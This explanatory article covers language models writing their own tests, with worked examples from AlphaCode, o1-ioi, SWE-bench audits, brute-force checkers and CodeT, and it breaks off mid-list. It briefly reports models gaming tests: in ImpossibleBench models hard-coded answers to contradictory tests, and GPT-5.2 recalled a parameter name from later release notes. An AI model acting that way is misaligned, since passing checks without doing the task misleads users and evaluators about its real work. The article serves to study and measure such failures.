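# Whether AI systems can write their own tests, and what agreement between generated tests and generated programs shows

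## Test cases, specifications and the three jobs a model can be given

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Programmers have traditionally written these checks by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write programs, and because a test is a short piece of code, they can write tests too. When the same model writes both a program and its tests, interpreting a pass takes some care. Most of the terms needed to do this are older than language models, and one small function is enough to introduce them.

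### Inputs, expected outputs and specifications

The function takes a list of numbers and returns the median, which is the middle number once the list is in order or, if the list has an even number of entries, the average of the two middle ones. For the input 3, 1, 2, the expected output is 2. A test case, or test, is an input together with a condition on the output, usually that it equals one expected output. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines passing a test as running without an error and producing the expected output.

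Several tests for the same function make a test suite. CheckiO, a website of programming exercises, gives four for the median:

- [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give 3
- [3, 1, 2, 5, 3] should give 3
- [1, 300, 2, 200, 1] should give 2
- [3, 6, 20, 99, 10, 15] should give 12.5

Each list has a purpose, and *Median solution in Creative category for Median*, which vvm70 posted on the site, labels them "Sorted list", "Not sorted list", "It's not an average" and "Even length". The sorted list is nearly useless on its own, since a program that returns the mean passes it, as does one that never sorts.

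A specification is a statement, in words, code or logic, of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The sentence that defined the median above is one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning* (2025) defines the median formally as the number at position (n + 1)/2 in a sorted list of n numbers if n is odd, and half the sum of the numbers at positions n/2 and n/2 + 1 if n is even. A specification must also define which inputs are allowed. CheckiO's median exercise allows lists of 2 to 1,000 numbers, each at least 0 and below a million, which excludes the empty list. The median exercise at Invent with Python, a site for people learning the language, allows an empty list and requires the special value None as the output.

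The four tests check a program on only four lists. CheckiO's limits allow more than 10^6000 lists of whole numbers alone, far too many for any suite to cover. A program that stored the four lists with their answers and returned 0 for any other input would pass all four tests and be wrong on nearly every other list. Nobody would write that program by accident, but similar faults do occur by accident. CraigWelch (2020), in *Error in median()*, reported that the median function in the standard library of the Euphoria programming language returned the first entry of any list with fewer than three numbers, so that 7, 9 gave 7 and 9, 7 gave 9. A program with only this fault would pass all of CheckiO's examples, because each has five or six numbers.

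Adding tests checks more of a specification, but not all of it. Invent with Python shuffles one list of nine numbers a thousand times and requires the answer 6 each time. This is a good way to catch a program that depends on the order of the list, but it doesn't check how the program handles lists of two numbers.

### The oracle problem

Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) points out that a line such as "mult(2, 3) == 6" both calls the function and compares the result with an expected value. Choosing inputs is easy, since a computer can generate random lists indefinitely, but somebody has to know the median of each list before it can become a test. This is the oracle problem, a test oracle being any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that nearly four decades of work on generating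 inputs automatically had left this problem largely unsolved. They write that a human is the last resort when there is no formal specification or other source of right answers.

A person can work out the correct median by hand, but Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that nobody can do this for some programs' answers. Barr and colleagues quote her description of these as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". One old remedy is the pseudo-oracle, a second program that other people write independently for the same task. If the two programs give different answers, at least one is wrong, but matching answers don't prove that either is right, because both programs may contain the same mistake.

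An oracle can be wrong in two ways. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls them the miss, where a wrong program passes, and the false alarm, where a correct program fails. A false alarm produces a failure that somebody can investigate, but a miss gives the same result as a correct program passing.

What somebody writes down can also differ from what they want. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, reserve the word "specification" for the true requirements and warn that the written ones will quite likely differ from them. The word more commonly means the written statement, which can be wrong or incomplete. For example, "Return the middle value of a list" is incomplete because it does not define the middle value for lists of even length.

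### Three jobs

A model can meet the oracle problem at three different points, depending on how much people have already done for it.

In the first job, people supply the problem and the tests, and the model only writes programs. It usually writes several for the same problem, called candidate programs, and a computer runs each one against the supplied tests. Suppose a model writes four programs for the median. Program A follows the definition. Program B does not sort the numbers. Program C returns the mean. Program D sorts the numbers and is right for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it averages the wrong two numbers, each one place too far along. Given six numbers, it averages the fourth and fifth instead of the third and fourth. Only Program A passes all four CheckiO tests.

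The model needs no expected outputs for this. It has to produce at least one right program among the candidates, and the supplied tests then reject any program whose fault they exercise. Programs with other faults can still pass. For example, a fifth program with Euphoria's two-number fault would pass alongside A, and the results would not distinguish the two. A mistake in a supplied test causes the right program to be rejected.

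In the second job, people state the problem and the model writes the tests. The model must now supply the expected outputs and choose inputs that make plausible wrong programs fail. Working out the outputs is not trivial, and *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) gives it to a separate "calculator" step. In the prompt's example, a model receives the list [1, 3, 2, 5], runs code to sort it, checks whether the length is even, averages the two middle numbers and then writes the test with 2.5 as the expected output. A program that computes the median follows the same steps, so a model that gets one of them wrong in the program may well get it wrong in the test.

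*Safurai 001* (2023), a paper on a coding assistant, contains a slip of this sort. In a sample conversation the assistant gives 15.0 as the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]. In order, the numbers are -10, 4, 6, 10, 20, 1000, so the median is 8. The figure 15 is the average of the fourth and fifth, which is precisely what program D returns. (The negative number puts this list outside CheckiO's limits, though not outside the ordinary definition.)

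With this as a fifth test, the results form a pass table, a grid with a row for each candidate program and a column for each test:

| Candidate program | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] → 3 | [3, 1, 2, 5, 3] → 3 | [1, 300, 2, 200, 1] → 2 | [3, 6, 20, 99, 10, 15] → 12.5 | [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] → 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B: does not sort | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
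| C: returns the mean | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| D: one place too far | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

A and D each pass four of the five tests. Someone who knew that the last test was wrong would pick A, but the table records only passes and failures, so it can't separate the two programs. A failure shows that the program and the test disagree, but not which one is wrong. D and the last test have a shared error, meaning that both contain the same mistake even though they were meant to check each other. D therefore passes that test, and selection methods count passes in a program's favour. Dual execution agreement, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses a whole table of this kind to find groups of programs and tests that support one another.

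Gaps in the problem statement cause a different kind of problem. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) treat a task description as a lossy compression of the algorithm someone had in mind, and derive a bound in which one part of the loss remains however often the model runs its code. For example, if the task is "return the middle value of a list", a model could run programs on [1, 2, 3, 4] indefinitely without learning whether the person wanted 2, 2.5 or 3.

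In the third job, the model is given nothing and writes a new problem, which consists of a specification, at least one example of an acceptable answer, and some counterexamples. Counterexamples are outputs or programs that the specification must reject, and they are included to show that it is strict enough. For example, the model might pose the problem of finding a list's median without mentioning sorting, which would give away the method. The paper with the formal definition also proves that no number has a smaller total distance to the entries of the list than the median does. The specification could therefore read "return a number whose total distance to the entries is as small as possible".

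For the list 1, 5, 9, the condition accepts 5, with a total distance of 8, and rejects the counterexample 1, with a total of 12. Both results are right, and the model could stop there. But for 1, 2, 3, 4, every number from 2 to 3 has a total distance of 4, so the condition accepts them all instead of only the correct answer, 2.5. A counterexample for a list of even length, such as the output 3 for this one, would have exposed the problem. Adding a rule that the answer in a tie is the midpoint of the tied range fixes it.

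A model's counterexamples are only as good as the near misses it generates. They also can't protect against an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose its specification defines the median of an even-length list as the upper of the two middle numbers, and it gives 3 as the example for 1, 2, 3, 4 and lists 2.5 as a counterexample. The specification, example and counterexample all agree, so a program can solve the problem and have its answers checked, but it is a different problem from finding the median. That may not matter if any well-formed exercise will do, but it matters a good deal if somebody later takes a correct answer as evidence that a model can compute medians.

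### Measuring a test suite

The tests in a pass table are used to judge programs. Checking the tests themselves requires a reference program, one that everyone concerned accepts as correct. A generated test is valid if the reference program passes it, and the validity rate is the share of generated tests that are valid. With A as the reference, four of the five tests in the table are valid, so the validity rate is 80%.

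Validity shows that the tests raise no false alarms on the reference program. Checking whether they miss faults requires incorrect programs, such as mutants. A mutant is a copy of a correct program with one deliberate fault. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a 1971 student paper and illustrate it with a program in which an "and" becomes an "or". A test suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Using small faults in place of real ones relies on two assumptions that Jia and Harman set out: that competent programmers write programs close to the correct one, and that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will detect most complicated ones.

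Take four mutants of program A. The first skips the sorting. The second goes one place too far on even lengths, like D. The third discards repeated numbers before it looks for the middle. The fourth has Euphoria's fault and returns the first entry of any list with fewer than three numbers. Now compare four suites:

| Test suite | Validity rate | Mutants that valid tests kill | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
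| [5] → 5, [4, 4, 4] → 4, [7, 7, 7, 7] → 7 | 3/3 = 100% | none | 0/4 = 0% |
| The four CheckiO tests | 4/4 = 100% | first, second, third | 3/4 = 75% |
| The same four and [9, 7] → 8 | 5/5 = 100% | all | 4/4 = 100% |
| The same four and [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] → 15 | 4/5 = 80% | first, second, third | 3/4 = 75% |

The first suite is valid because all its expected outputs are correct, but it kills no faulty programs. In a list of identical numbers, it makes no difference whether a program sorts, which position it reads or whether it drops repeats. Weak conditions also let faulty programs pass. Staats and colleagues note that an oracle that approves every program still meets an earlier testing theory's requirement that correct programs pass.

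The last row shows why the score should count only valid tests. The fourth mutant correctly returns 8 for the six-number list, but the faulty test fails it because the test's expected answer is wrong. Counting this as a kill would raise the score to 100%. A test that fails on every program would kill every mutant, so *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) removes all tests that fail on the reference program before computing the score.

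No test can detect some mutants, because they always return the same result as the original program. For example, a copy of A that sorts from largest to smallest returns the same median for every list. Jia and Harman leave these equivalent mutants out of the count, though no program can identify all of them automatically. A score of 100% also covers only the mutants that somebody thought to make, so other wrong programs can still pass. The program with the stored answers passes the entire third suite once it has an extra entry for [9, 7].

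The last kind of weakness comes from where a test gets its condition. A restating test repeats the wording of the problem or the logic of the program, so it adds no independent condition on behaviour. If the program contains a mistake, a test that copies its logic contains the mistake too and passes. For program D, such a test would sort the six numbers, average the fourth and fifth, and compare the result with D's output, so it would pass on every list of six. The total-distance condition is loose, but it shares no steps with D, and it rejects D's answer of 15 for the six-number list because the total distance is 1,040 from 15 and only 1,030 from 8.

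## Choosing programs with supplied tests, from AlphaCode to self-written brute-force checkers

Researchers have studied the first job, in which people supply both the problem and the tests, most closely in programming contests. A contest problem has a written statement, limits on input size and running time, and one or two example tests. Contestants submit programs, and each program must pass every test in a larger hidden set within the time limit.

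A classic exercise of this type is to find the maximum subarray sum, which is the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring entries in a list of whole numbers. For the list 2, -3, 4, -1, the answer is 4, because the entry 4 alone has a larger sum than any other run.

### How AlphaCode chose its submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode was an early system that could compete with human contestants. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, report an average finish in the top 54.3% across ten simulated contests on Codeforces, a popular contest website. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. To vary the programs, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and its prompts included randomly chosen labels, such as a type of algorithm or a difficulty rating.

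It then ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99% of them. No programs were left for roughly one problem in ten, while tens of thousands remained for many others. The problems in the researchers' evaluation sets had fewer than two example tests on average, so passing them was weak evidence that a program was correct.

Many of the surviving programs did the same thing in different code, so AlphaCode could have used all ten submissions on the same mistake. The researchers therefore trained a second model to generate new inputs from a problem statement. AlphaCode ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

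The second model produced inputs without expected outputs, so it did not write complete tests. AlphaCode could use the inputs to compare programs with each other, but not with a right answer. Suppose 100 programs for the maximum subarray sum pass the example [2, -3, 4, -1] → 4. Forty are correct, and the other sixty return 0 whenever every number in the list is negative. The second model generates the list [-3, -1, -2]. The forty correct programs return -1 and the other sixty return 0, so AlphaCode can separate the two groups but can't tell which is right. It would submit a program from the larger group first. If the hidden tests include a list of only negative numbers, that program fails, and the next submission, from the group of forty, succeeds.

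Starting with the largest group worked best in the experiments. Li and colleagues suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike. The example above is an exception, and AlphaCode could still solve such a problem only because it had ten attempts and the contest's own tests to judge them.

Grouping brought a modest gain. With a million programs per problem, the largest model solved 31.8% of the validation problems without it and 34.2% with it. A perfect method of selection would have solved many more from the same programs. (Chen and colleagues later used this kind of grouping as a point of comparison for CodeT.)

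OpenAI used much the same procedure two years later in o1-ioi, a system it built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and grouped them by their outputs on 256 random inputs. It also wrote validators, small programs that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and kept an input if at least 75% of them accepted it. The system then ranked the programs by combining a learned score with their results on the public tests, and chose 50 to submit.

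These 50 submissions earned 213 points. Fifty programs picked at random would have earned 156 on average, and submitting all 10,000 programs per problem would have earned 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but it fell short because it could not pick them out. On Codeforces, where players have ratings as in chess, o1-ioi's rating rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI rejected programs that failed the public tests, a handful of tests with known answers. The comparisons and scores used in the rest of the selection procedure added less, raising the rating to 2214.

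*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that still uses this method, grouping programs that produce identical outputs on inputs that a model wrote and validators screened.

### Wrong programs that pass, and right ones that fail

Hidden tests can be weak too. For each of several datasets, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand. The datasets included APPS and CodeContests, which contain contest-style problems, and HumanEval, where the task is to write short Python functions.

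| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after extra tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The number of candidate programs matters as well as the number of tests, because each additional wrong program is another chance for one to pass them all. A test suite that is adequate for checking one careful programmer's work can be far too weak for choosing among a million generated programs. The model wrote that many per problem for CodeContests, but only 200 for HumanEval.

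To strengthen the tests in CodeContests, Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing inputs, ran 30 correct human programs on each new input, and kept it if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The human programs served as the oracle, which is possible when building a dataset but not during a contest, because contestants aren't given a correct program.

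The new tests reduced the misses, but CodeContests still produced many false alarms. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, ran nearly 196,000 human submissions, half of them correct, against the tests in several datasets. The CodeContests tests rejected 46.3% of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues report that invalid inputs often cause such rejections in existing datasets. A correct program may crash or return something odd on an input that the problem's rules exclude. Invalid inputs did little harm when AlphaCode grouped programs, since they could still separate programs that behaved differently, but an invalid input with an expected output attached can make a correct program fail.

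Tests for everyday software pose a further difficulty, because programmers usually write them to check one particular change, not to judge other people's solutions. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses such tests. Each problem gives a model a bug report and the code from an open-source Python project. The model must fix the bug without seeing the tests, which come from the change the project's own programmers made. For SWE-bench Verified, a 2024 selection of 500 problems, three experts reviewed each problem to exclude unfair ones.

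OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this review missed many flawed problems. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the code that the description never mentioned. One task, for example, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description does not give that name, so a working solution that uses another one fails before the tests check any behaviour.

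In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function for finding roots, but the original change fixed three, and the tests cover all of them. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, and the other 362 problems were not audited. OpenAI started from problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find false alarms and unlikely to find misses, since a test that lets wrong programs through rarely shows up as a failure. Passing a flawed test can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter name from the project's later release notes. Epoch AI's page of *SWE-bench Verified*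 scores now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but by July it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. This audit did look for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

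The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have reached 80.3% only by also passing broken tasks that make up between 8% and 14% of the whole benchmark. Some of those passes may come from weak tests and others from details the model guessed or remembered, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them from real fixes.

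Programs can pass tests without doing what the task requires. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) showed this in *ImpossibleBench*, using tests that contradicted the written task. Models sometimes passed these tests by writing code that returned a special answer for the test's input.

### Computing expected outputs with a slow program

A model that could work out correct outputs for its own test inputs would not have to depend on a few supplied examples. For many contest problems this is fairly simple, because the hard part is finding a fast method, and a slow one is often obvious from the problem statement. The model can write a brute-force program, which tries every possibility, and check a faster program against it on small inputs.

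For the maximum subarray sum, the brute-force program adds up every run of consecutive numbers and returns the largest total. The list 2, -3, 4, -1 has ten runs, so this takes almost no time. A list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion runs, too many to add up within a contest's time limit.

The usual fast solution, Kadane's algorithm, goes through the list once and keeps track of the largest sum of a run ending at the current entry and the largest sum found so far. At each new entry, the program either extends the previous run or starts again from that entry alone, whichever gives the larger sum. On 2, -3, 4, -1, the largest sums ending at each entry are 2, -1, 4 and 3, so the answer is 4.

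A common mistake is to start both numbers at 0 and reset the first to 0 whenever it would become negative. The first number then goes 2, 0, 4, 3, and the program still returns 4. But on [-3, -1, -2] it returns 0, while the brute-force program returns -1.

Small inputs are good at exposing this sort of fault. There are 399 lists of one, two or three numbers between -3 and 3, and a computer can run both programs on all of them in an instant. The programs give different answers on the 39 lists in which every number is negative. In a random list of 100 numbers from the same range, the chance that all are negative is less than one in 10^36, so a few thousand such lists would almost certainly miss the fault. But small inputs can't show that a program is too slow, or that a total becomes too large for the number type used to store it.

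This approach depends on the brute-force program being right more often than the fast one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ALGO*, tested this by asking ChatGPT for both kinds of program and ignoring the time limit when judging them:

| Problems | Brute-force programs correct | Efficient programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (interview-style exercises) | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
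| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The advantage is large on the first two sets and absent on HumanEval. The description in a HumanEval problem more or less determines the program, and there is no clever algorithm to find, so a model gains nothing by writing a slow version first.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the resulting tests select programs. ChatGPT wrote 20 programs for each CodeContests problem, and one was submitted. Choosing it with the example tests solved 4.4% of the problems. Tests whose expected outputs ChatGPT had written directly raised this to 6.8%, and tests whose expected outputs came from running a brute-force program raised it to 12.0%. The brute-force tests had a smaller advantage over the example tests when seven submissions were allowed, solving 14.0% of the problems against 12.2%.

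In *ALGO*, the researchers set up this procedure and told the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 began to do something similar without such instructions after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a brute-force program and compared its outputs with those of its optimised one. In the published example, it makes at most 30 comparisons on random strings of the letters a and b, none longer than four letters, before it prints that the tests passed. This check is light, but it takes very little compute and could catch many ordinary slips.

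An early version of o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with its full selection procedure. A later version of o3 attempted the 2024 Olympiad problems after the event and scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions, compared with 213 for o1-ioi. OpenAI argues that techniques such as brute-force checking made the hand-built grouping and ranking unnecessary. That may be so, but o3 also had more training and was better at writing programs in the first place. OpenAI does not give a score for o3 without the brute-force checks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them.

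AutoCode, the system from Zhou and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the effect of the check. For existing problems, a reference program provides the expected outputs, so AutoCode doesn't need brute force, and the model writes inputs meant to be valid and demanding. To screen out invalid inputs, the model also writes three validators and 40 trial inputs, 30 of which narrowly break the rules, and AutoCode keeps the validator that classifies the most trial inputs correctly. On 7,538 problems, its tests matched the official verdict on 91.1% of human submissions, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier dataset, but they still rejected 14.1% of correct programs. On 720 recent Codeforces problems the agreement was 98.7%, which isn't directly comparable with the 91.1% because a newer model wrote the tests and language models wrote the submissions.

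AutoCode also writes new problems, for which no reference program exists. The model writes a statement, a fast program and a brute-force program. AutoCode keeps the problem only if the two programs give consistent answers on every test that the brute-force program finishes in time. Zhou and colleagues report that this step removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct fast programs from 86% to 94%.

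If the 27% refers to all the problems, the check removes 27 of every 100. Of those 100, 14 start with a wrong fast program, and about four of the 73 that remain (6%) still have one. So the check caught about ten of the 14 wrong programs, but it also discarded about 17 problems whose fast program was right. Zhou and colleagues describe the brute-force program as very unlikely to be incorrect, but judging by these numbers, disagreements probably often had a cause other than a mistake in the fast program, and a faulty brute-force program is an obvious candidate. Losing good problems is acceptable when a model can write more of them, but less so for someone who needs the solution to one particular problem.

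### Coding slips and misreadings

A brute-force program is a pseudo-oracle that the same model writes, so its value depends on whether it gives the same wrong answers as the program it checks. Kadane's algorithm has a line that determines when to abandon a run. The brute-force program has no such line, so it can't repeat a mistake made there. For the two to agree on a wrong answer, the brute-force program would need a different mistake that produced the same output on the same lists. Experiments on separately generated programs have measured how often this happens, but using two algorithms removes the simplest cause, which is writing the same faulty line twice.

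Comparing the two programs does not catch a mistake in interpreting the problem that affects both. Suppose the model writes them without applying the rule that a run must contain at least one entry. The brute-force program then includes the empty run, with a sum of 0, among the possibilities, and the fast program resets to 0. Both programs allow empty runs, so their answers agree even when they are wrong for the original problem.

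| Program | [2, -3, 4, -1] | [-3, -1, -2] |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force, at least one entry | 4 | -1 |
| Kadane's algorithm, correct | 4 | -1 |
| Kadane's algorithm, resetting to 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Brute force, empty run allowed | 4 | 0 |

A slip or a misreading can produce the same third program. If it was a slip, the model checks the third program against the first and finds the fault on 39 of the 399 small lists. If it was a misreading, the model checks the third program against the fourth, and the two agree on all 399. They would also agree on every longer list, so more testing would not help.

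A supplied test can catch this mistake because its expected output comes from someone who knows what the problem means. Both programs that allow an empty run would fail the example [-3, -1, -2] → -1, though they would pass [2, -3, 4, -1] → 4. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each brute-force program until it passed all the supplied examples, but 28% of the brute-force programs for CodeContests were still wrong.

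## CodeT, where one model writes both the programs and the tests

Outside programming contests, people who ask a model for a function rarely supply any tests. CodeT, a method that Chen and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2022, has the model write its own. They tried it with five models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Each model wrote many programs and many tests for the same problem, and CodeT then chose one of the programs, even though any of the tests could be wrong.

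### Getting a model to write tests

To get a program, CodeT gives the model the start of a Python file, which contains the function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function by continuing the file.

To get tests, CodeT adds three things to the same text: the Python keyword "pass" in place of the function's code, a comment that says "check the correctness of" followed by the function's name, and the keyword "assert", which begins a statement that raises an error if a condition is false. The obvious continuation is a call to the function and an expected output.

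For each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the model answered this prompt 100 times. CodeT kept the first five well-formed assertions from each answer, which produced an average of 391 tests per problem for code-davinci-002. An assertion counted as well-formed if it was valid Python and called the right function, but its expected output was not checked.

HumanEval's descriptions usually include a few examples with correct outputs, which Chen and colleagues removed so that the model could not copy them. With the examples left in, CodeT solved 74.8% of the problems instead of 65.8%, although the accuracy of a single program hardly changed.

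### Scoring groups of programs

CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then returns any program from the group with the highest score. Chen and colleagues call this dual execution agreement, because a program ranks higher both when it passes more tests and when more programs pass the same ones.

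Their example is the task "return the square of a number", with three programs and five tests. Suppose that two of the programs square the number in different ways and the third doubles it by mistake, and that two of the tests contain the same mistake:

| Program | 1 → 1 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 6 | 4 → 8 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First squaring program | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
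| Second squaring program | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| Doubling program | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |

CodeT gives the two squaring programs a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and the doubling program a score of 1 × 4 = 4, so it correctly chooses a squaring program. Counting passes alone would favor the doubling program, which passes four tests to the squaring programs' three.

Adding a second copy of the doubling program raises its group's score to 2 × 4 = 8, so CodeT chooses the wrong function. The tests haven't changed, and the copy adds no information about squares.

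Chen and colleagues state two assumptions that rule this out. The model must sample programs and tests independently and at random, and wrong programs must vary so much that two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. Under a simple probability model, a large group is then evidence of correctness. Copying the doubling program by hand would violate the first assumption. If the model itself wrote the program twice, that would violate the second, even if the samples were independent.

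Removing duplicate programs only partly solves the problem. With code-cushman-001, an older OpenAI model, deleting programs with identical text raised the HumanEval result from 44.5% to 46.9% but lowered the result on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, from 55.4% to 54.7%. It also leaves in programs that make the same mistake but are written differently, such as one that uses "n * 2" and another that uses "n + n".

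In the experiments, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs, because they considered passing more tests to be better evidence than having more programs in the group. In the square example, this leads to the same choices as plain multiplication, with scores of 4.24 against 4 before the copy and 4.24 against 5.66 after it. The square root does change the choice on other problems, such as writing a function that removes the vowels from a text. There, 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, and 41 programs that did not handle capital letters passed 147. Plain multiplication picks the incorrect programs, which score 6,027 against 5,270 for the correct ones. With the square root, the correct programs score higher, by 947 to 941.

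### How much the selection helped

This table shows the percentage of problems solved with code-davinci-002. The last column shows the percentage for which the model wrote at least one correct program, which is the most any selection method could have achieved.

| Benchmark | Programs per problem | Single program, no selection | CodeT | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
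| MBPP | 100 | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems | 50 | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

"Correct" here means passing the benchmark's own tests, which miss some faults. CodeT closed about 42% of the gap between a single program and perfect selection on HumanEval, and about 11% on CodeContests.

On the contest problems, supplied examples helped far more than CodeT. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues put an example back into the CodeContests descriptions and discarded every program that failed the examples. This raised the share of problems solved from 1.0% to 9.9%. In the same run, CodeT alone reached 3.2%, and applying it after the examples gave 9.6%, slightly less than the examples alone. The researchers attribute this to poor generated tests. On introductory APPS problems, where the model presumably wrote better tests, the combination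 solved 49.6%, compared with 43.6% for the examples alone.

CodeT also did better than grouping programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode had done. Chen and colleagues tested output grouping by running the programs on the inputs from CodeT's tests and choosing from the largest group. This method solved 55.1% of HumanEval and 62.0% of MBPP. One weakness of output grouping is that programs that always return 0 or an empty string can form a large group. CodeT gives these programs low scores because they fail most of the generated tests.

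That accounts for only a small part of the difference, though. When the researchers grouped programs by the tests they passed but ranked the groups by number of programs alone, the HumanEval result was still only 55.9%. Ranking by number of tests alone gave 58.4%, and using both counts gave 65.8%. For code-cushman-001, ranking by number of tests alone did worse than no selection, solving 29.9% of the problems instead of 33.5%.

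### Harmful tests and wrong majorities

Chen and colleagues checked the generated tests against HumanEval's reference programs and plotted the share of valid tests for each problem rather than giving one average. The plots show that OpenAI's models wrote far more accurate tests than InCoder and CodeGen, the two open models in the study.

An invalid test does no harm if no program passes it. If the model had written 3 → 7 for the square function, all three programs would have failed and no group would have gained. The test 3 → 6 does harm because it gives the doubling program a point. Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if the reference program fails it and at least one generated program passes it. The weaker models wrote more toxic tests. When the researchers kept CodeGen's programs but replaced its tests with those from code-davinci-002, the HumanEval result rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

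CodeT can improve results even with few tests. With at most ten tests per problem, code-davinci-002 solved 56.5% of HumanEval, an improvement half as large as CodeT's full gain.

With code-cushman-001, CodeT failed on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though a correct program was available. Four of the published cases, one success and three failures, show how the two counts can pull in different directions:

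| Task | Correct group | Wrong group | CodeT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero | 79 programs, 248 tests | 6 programs, 255 tests | correct |
| Detect whether the length of a text is a prime number | 9 programs, 222 tests | 20 programs, 205 tests | wrong |
| Sort a list in a direction that depends on its first and last values | 3 programs, 158 tests | 4 programs, 138 tests | wrong |
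| Find the minimum subarray sum | 7 programs, 96 tests | 16 programs, 102 tests | wrong |

In the bank task, the wrong programs only check whether there was a withdrawal. They pass more tests than the correct programs, but there are too few of them to rank higher. In the prime-number task, the wrong programs treat 1 as a prime. They pass fewer tests than the correct programs but rank higher because there are more of them.

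The sorting task has an unclear description. It mentions "sum( first index value, last index value)", and the wrong programs add up the whole list instead of the two end values. They outscore the correct ones, 276 points to 274.

The last case is the most troublesome because the wrong group has more programs and passes more tests, so no way of weighting the two counts would have chosen correctly. The task is to find the minimum subarray sum, which is the smallest total of any run of neighbouring entries. The wrong programs use a version of Kadane's algorithm that keeps the rule for finding the maximum, so they abandon a run when its total becomes negative, though a program looking for the minimum should keep it. On the list -1, -2, they return -2 instead of -3. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the 53 failures to unclear descriptions, missed corner cases and missing imports,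 and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

### Keeping the tests instead of the program

CodeT uses its tests to choose a program and has no further use for them. A programmer may want the tests more, for instance to write them before the code exists. ConVerTest, a system from February 2026, uses dual execution agreement for this purpose. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, describe three steps:

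1. The model writes the inputs for each test without an expected output. It then completes the test several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion.
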